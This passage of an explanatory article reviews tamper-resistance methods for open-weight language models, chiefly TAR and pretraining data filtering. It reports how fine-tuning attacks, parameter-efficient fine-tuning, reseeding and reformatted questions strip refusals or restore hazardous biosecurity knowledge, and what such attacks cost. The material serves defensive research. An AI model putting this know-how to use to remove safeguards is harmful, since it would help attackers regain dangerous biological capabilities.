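The 28 attacks had limited variety, since 20 of them used the same collection of biology text as some of the rehearsals. Four used text that was absent from TAR's training, including the two longest attacks, at 5,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR also withstood attacks of this strength. They accordingly wrote in their September abstract that the safeguards last for "thousands" of steps, but later reduced this to "hundreds" in the conference version. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too much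 on methods of this kind.

### A weaker result for refusals

TAR did much less for refusal training. Here the tamper-resistance loss rewards the attacked copy for favoring a refusal over a harmful answer. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks and measured how often harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of tests, got a harmful response. The rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

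Before any tampering, however, 31.4% of the attempts succeeded against the TAR model, more than twice the ordinary model's 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues say they were not trying to improve refusals before an attack, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. Without one, a developer using TAR would have made the model easier to misuse for people who never change the weights, while only slightly hindering those who do.

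One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker can overcome refusals just by making the model willing to answer, but to overcome the knowledge safeguard must teach the model the subject again or find a way to recover the knowledge.

### The attacks that got through

Two of the 28 biosecurity attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR is not robust to it. This is hard to see in the 31.3% average because two attacks have little effect on it. Even if both had fully succeeded, the other 26 would have averaged about 28%. The average matters little to an attacker, who can pick whichever method works.

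People who fine-tune open models at home often use parameter-efficient methods because they need less computing power. One LessWrong commenter thought TAR's failure to resist these methods was devastating to the paper's whole motivation, arguing that nobody fine-tunes open-weight models any other way. Another disagreed because developers can use TAR to train a model against any attacks they choose, presumably including these, but did not find it reassuring that resistance to one kind of fine-tuning had failed to carry over to another.

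Tamirisa and colleagues expected later researchers to fix the problem easily, and had some evidence for this. One kind of attack had broken an earlier version of TAR by bringing biosecurity accuracy back to 63.9%. After they added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, the full attack raised accuracy to only 24.7%, and average accuracy across all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%.

The same numbers could also support a pessimistic view. Until the team thought to include that one attack, the average attacker recovered more than half of the knowledge. The team found the weakness by testing its own model, which it could then retrain. Once a developer has published the weights, attackers can keep trying new methods against copies that nobody can patch.

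### What TAR could do for the 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many weights as the 8B model in these experiments. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight high-memory graphics processors and several memory-saving tricks for the 8B model, and they list the computing power needed for larger models as an unsolved problem. The 8B results also don't show how well a model containing much more knowledge would resist tampering.

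TAR also has to be applied before release, so it cannot protect the copies of the 405B that people have already downloaded. To protect a future model with TAR, Meta would have to stop publishing an unprotected base model alongside the protected one. *Immunization against harmful fine tuning attacks* assumes that developers will soon stop releasing capable models without safeguards, but concedes that this assumption may be too strong.

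In their limitations section, Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around it. They write that it should supplement other efforts to help defenders.

### Reception in August and September 2024

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, one of the paper's two senior authors, announced it in a LessWrong comment under the name Dan H, writing that the team had been working on the issue for months and had "made substantial progress on it". He had already said there that he had come to think robustness to attack was much more tractable for language models than he once believed, although progress with image models had been extremely slow.

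Some readers were wary. In an earlier exchange, a critic had accused Hendrycks's group of overselling RMU. Hendrycks defended the work but agreed that RMU does not remove knowledge completely, since an attacker can recover it. TAR's tests support him on that point.

Knight's WIRED article came out on 2 August, the day after the paper. Its headline about blocking misuse, though qualified with "could", is broader than the evidence, which was strong for three areas of knowledge in a small model but weak for refusals.

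A LessWrong roundup of August's safety papers was more measured. Its author listed TAR under "some success" at defending open models and credited it with substantial improvements over earlier methods, but pointed out that parameter-efficient fine-tuning quickly broke the defence. The author also thought that one small experiment left it unclear how much harder TAR makes harmless fine-tuning, and wanted to know how well the defence would hold against harmful data unlike the data used to build it.

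## Later tests of TAR and the case for filtering training data

In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues from Princeton University and Google published tests of the models that the TAR team had released. They used only attacks of the kind TAR was meant to resist, and reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the evaluation could make the defence fail.

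Qi and colleagues reran three attacks from the original paper five times each, using the TAR team's own code and changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the training text. Before the attacks, the defended model scored about 25% on the biosecurity part of WMDP. The TAR paper had reported that two of the attacks did not raise this score and that the third raised it to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the five runs, so there is no reason to doubt them. But the best run of every attack passed 60%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model, so an attacker who failed the first time might succeed by trying again with a different seed.

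Attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used alternative. On the first model the TAR team released, changing the format of the test questions raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning. In another test, the biosecurity score largely recovered after fine-tuning that should have taught the model nothing about the subject. Qi and colleagues concluded that the knowledge was probably still in the model, and that researchers should be careful about calling such methods "unlearning". RepNoise, the earlier defence they tested alongside TAR, had similar problems.

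A corrected TAR model no longer had the question-format weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Tests on a wider range of tasks than the original paper covered showed a notable loss of ability. The model also answered some harmful requests that the ordinary Llama model would have refused.

### Average-case safety and worst-case security

Fine-tuning an open model for an innocent purpose can remove its safeguards by accident. A developer may want to know how likely this is for an average user, which Qi and colleagues call average-case safety. Worst-case security is a much harder standard, because the safeguard must hold against every attacker, including the most skilled and persistent. Qi and colleagues judged TAR by the second standard, as its authors had, because a single successful attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

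No safeguard can meet that standard against unconstrained attackers, so they suggest borrowing a practice from the makers of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer could likewise state which changes to the weights a safeguard resists and for how long, and then test it hard within those limits.

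The comparison makes open-weight models look slightly more secure than they are. A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard or the police may arrive in that time. Nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model, and an attacker who ruins one copy can start on another. A rating in fine-tuning steps therefore estimates the cost of attacking the model.

Qi and colleagues accept that a defence which fails in the worst case might still require more effort from attackers on average, which could be valuable, but they did not try to measure this effect. They also think that protecting ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident would be real progress, as long as developers say that this is what they have achieved.

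### How the TAR results changed

The TAR team had already found one of the faults. They announced on 14 October, in the official repository for *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that they had trained a new biosecurity model after discovering contaminated data. The supposedly harmless text used to preserve the model's general ability contained a significant amount of the material the model was meant to forget, so one part of the training had been working against the other. Qi and colleagues used the new model for most of their tests, at the TAR team's request.

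The second fault was in the order of the data. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks presented text only in orders that also appeared in the rehearsals. This made the original tests easier than intended. With the fault corrected, the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varied from run to run, but the safeguard behaved consistently for 500 steps in nearly all the attacks.

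This is why the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, claims resistance to only "hundreds" of steps. It covers 26 biosecurity attacks instead of 28 and averages each score over three runs. TAR's biosecurity average rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. RMU, the older unlearning method, also did worse, rising from 57.7% to 64.9%, so TAR's lead grew slightly. TAR's averages for chemical security and cybersecurity hardly changed, at 27.1% and 28.6%.

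The new paper also gives the result of every attack. For biosecurity, the scores fall into three groups:

| Accuracy after the attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 24–30% | 18 |
| 43–44% | 2 |
| 52–68% | 6 |

Attackers brought the model to an average of 35.2%, regaining 10.2 of the 45.5 points between guessing and the undefended model, or about 22%. But hardly any attack ended near that average. Half left the model at 25% or below and so regained nothing, while the strongest reached 68%, regaining about 95% of the gap. That 68% is an average of three runs, so the best single run may have scored higher.

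The average is a reasonable way to compare TAR with RMU, since both faced the same attacks, and to see whether a new version of TAR has improved. The 68% matters more to a company deciding whether to release a model with dangerous knowledge. Someone who picked attacks from the list at random, without repeating any, would need just under four attempts on average to find one of the six that passed 50%, which is only a little more work than removing an ordinary safeguard.

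TAR held up better in the other two subjects. The strongest attacks reached 38% in chemical security and 36% in cybersecurity, restoring a little over half of the undefended model's knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, had long been interested in never teaching models that material, according to Goldman's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about the lab's research, argues that developers have been retrofitting open models with safeguards designed for models behind an API. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a request.

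Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data would also deal with the problem of unprotected base models, because the base model would lack the knowledge too.

EleutherAI tested the idea with Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for about 6,000 terms that are common in hazardous biology papers and rare elsewhere. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data, as more than 90% did.
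2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that it judges hazardous.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the version that worked best, the second stage reviewed only the text for the last part of training. For the main part, the team discarded everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents. They were surprised by how little this harmed the model's other abilities.

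They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data, with everything else kept the same, so any difference between them should come from the filtering. This is a cleaner experiment than anyone can run on a model Meta has already trained.

On the biosecurity part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. The TAR studies used the ordinary test, so some of their scores around 45% might reflect test-taking skill more than knowledge of biology, although that is a less likely explanation for scores above 60%.

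### Resistance to 10,000 steps

The filtered models started near chance on the harder version of the test. The team then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of expert-selected biology papers, the kind of text the test questions came from. The models learned from these papers but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. EleutherAI calls this "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" because it does not expect filtering to hold against an unlimited supply of good data.

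For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it handles hazardous material. It worked about as well as filtering while the weights stayed unchanged, but a small amount of fine-tuning undid it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text brought the hazardous knowledge back, whereas it had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's improvement over earlier methods at more than tenfold.

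The EleutherAI team did not test TAR because they considered it computationally demanding and fragile, citing results from Qi and colleagues and another group. The figures of 10,000 steps for filtering and 500 for TAR are therefore not directly comparable, since they come from different models, attacks and tests. The EleutherAI models also had less biosecurity knowledge to remove. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the ordinary biosecurity test, while Llama 3's 8B model scores 70.5%.

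The team also added false information about hazardous biology to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but does much less to reduce a model's general willingness to cause offence or comply with harmful requests. If they are right, developers would still need refusal training, despite its weaknesses.

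### Information from outside the model

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. This limitation matters more now that people routinely connect models to search engines and document collections.

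Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so the team combined it with filtering, which gave better protection across most of the attacks. None of the models held up when they were fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstract supplied. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody with a search tool could have found the paper without the model, which would limit how much the model helps. That argument is fair when the abstract contains the whole solution, as it did in this test, but weaker when a task involves finding twenty papers and working out how they fit together.

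### What an attack costs

O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough, and concede that it is "not a very large amount". Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. Each attack in the study took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. By a rough calculation, renting them for that long would cost $100 to $200.

They reply that data may cost much more than computing. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying collections of papers cost over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and hire experts to assemble good material. Truly dangerous material could be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless substitute used in research. But the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions, and the team acknowledges that nobody knows how good the data has to be. The data argument is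 plausible, and the case that filtering would stop a well-funded attacker depends mostly on it.

Any safeguard that relies on the cost of computing also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of training halved every year, an attack would have to cost at least $80,000 today to still cost $10,000 in three years. The protection that filtering offers is also limited by the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch, since nobody would pay more than that to retrain a filtered one.

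A larger model costs more to fine-tune. The 405B has about 59 times as many parameters as the EleutherAI models, so if it needed the same number of steps, the $100 to $200 would become roughly $6,000 to $12,000. That might put off a hobbyist, but the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case testing had millions of dollars. The 405B might well need fewer steps, because larger models tend to learn more from each example and may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects.

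Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from the training data of a series of models and found that filtering was more effective for larger models. When they removed whole documents, their largest model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. When they removed individual words and fragments, it did about as well as one trained with less than 1/7,000. However, their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and these figures measure how little a model learns in pretraining, which may not predict well how quickly an attacker could teach it the filtered material.

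Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the second quantity more directly in *DETER*. They combined filtering with training that actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. A developer could add this training to a filter, but nobody has shown that the advantage holds in a model hundreds of times larger.

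Some developers already filter their training data. Goldman quotes OpenAI's statement that it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of gpt-oss, yet the version OpenAI altered for worst-case tests still beat human experts on one set of biology questions. OpenAI has not said how much text it removed, so the result is weak evidence of how well filtering can work, but it suggests that a filter will not stop a well-funded, expert attacker. Biderman complained to Goldman that the big companies "are incredibly secretive", and hoped that publishing the method would let others improve on it.

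Filtering is also the usual safeguard for open models trained on genomes and proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. An earlier evaluation, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), examined whether such models retained some of the abilities that filtering was meant to remove or could regain them, and stressed the limits of current practice.

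### Evaluations in 2026

Much of the dispute over TAR arose because researchers chose their own attacks and their own ways of scoring them. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of both. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences added after pretraining were largely unsuccessful. It also found that the difference in resistance between base models and versions given further training went in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, a Chinese model family. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary safety training makes a model harder or easier to tamper with.

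*TamperTest*, another 2026 benchmark, measures safety and general ability throughout an attack, whereas most evaluations measure them only at the beginning and the end. This is useful because, as the TAR results show, a defence that is reliable at 500 steps can be unreliable at 1,000. The benchmark combines the measurements into a single score for each model, which makes comparison easier but could hide a late collapse, much as TAR's average hid its worst results. *TamperTest* also found failures in existing defences.

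TAR did badly again in May, when *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested it together with SEAM, a newer method designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker, and found that simple attacks worked against both. Evaluations such as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards of this kind are also weak against methods that need no fine-tuning.

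In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer, from training data to monitoring models after release. One is how well filtering training data works when a model can look up what was removed. People who know a subject are better at searching for answers about it, so a model that has never learned virology might be worse at finding and using information about it. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, nobody had directly tested this in a large model.
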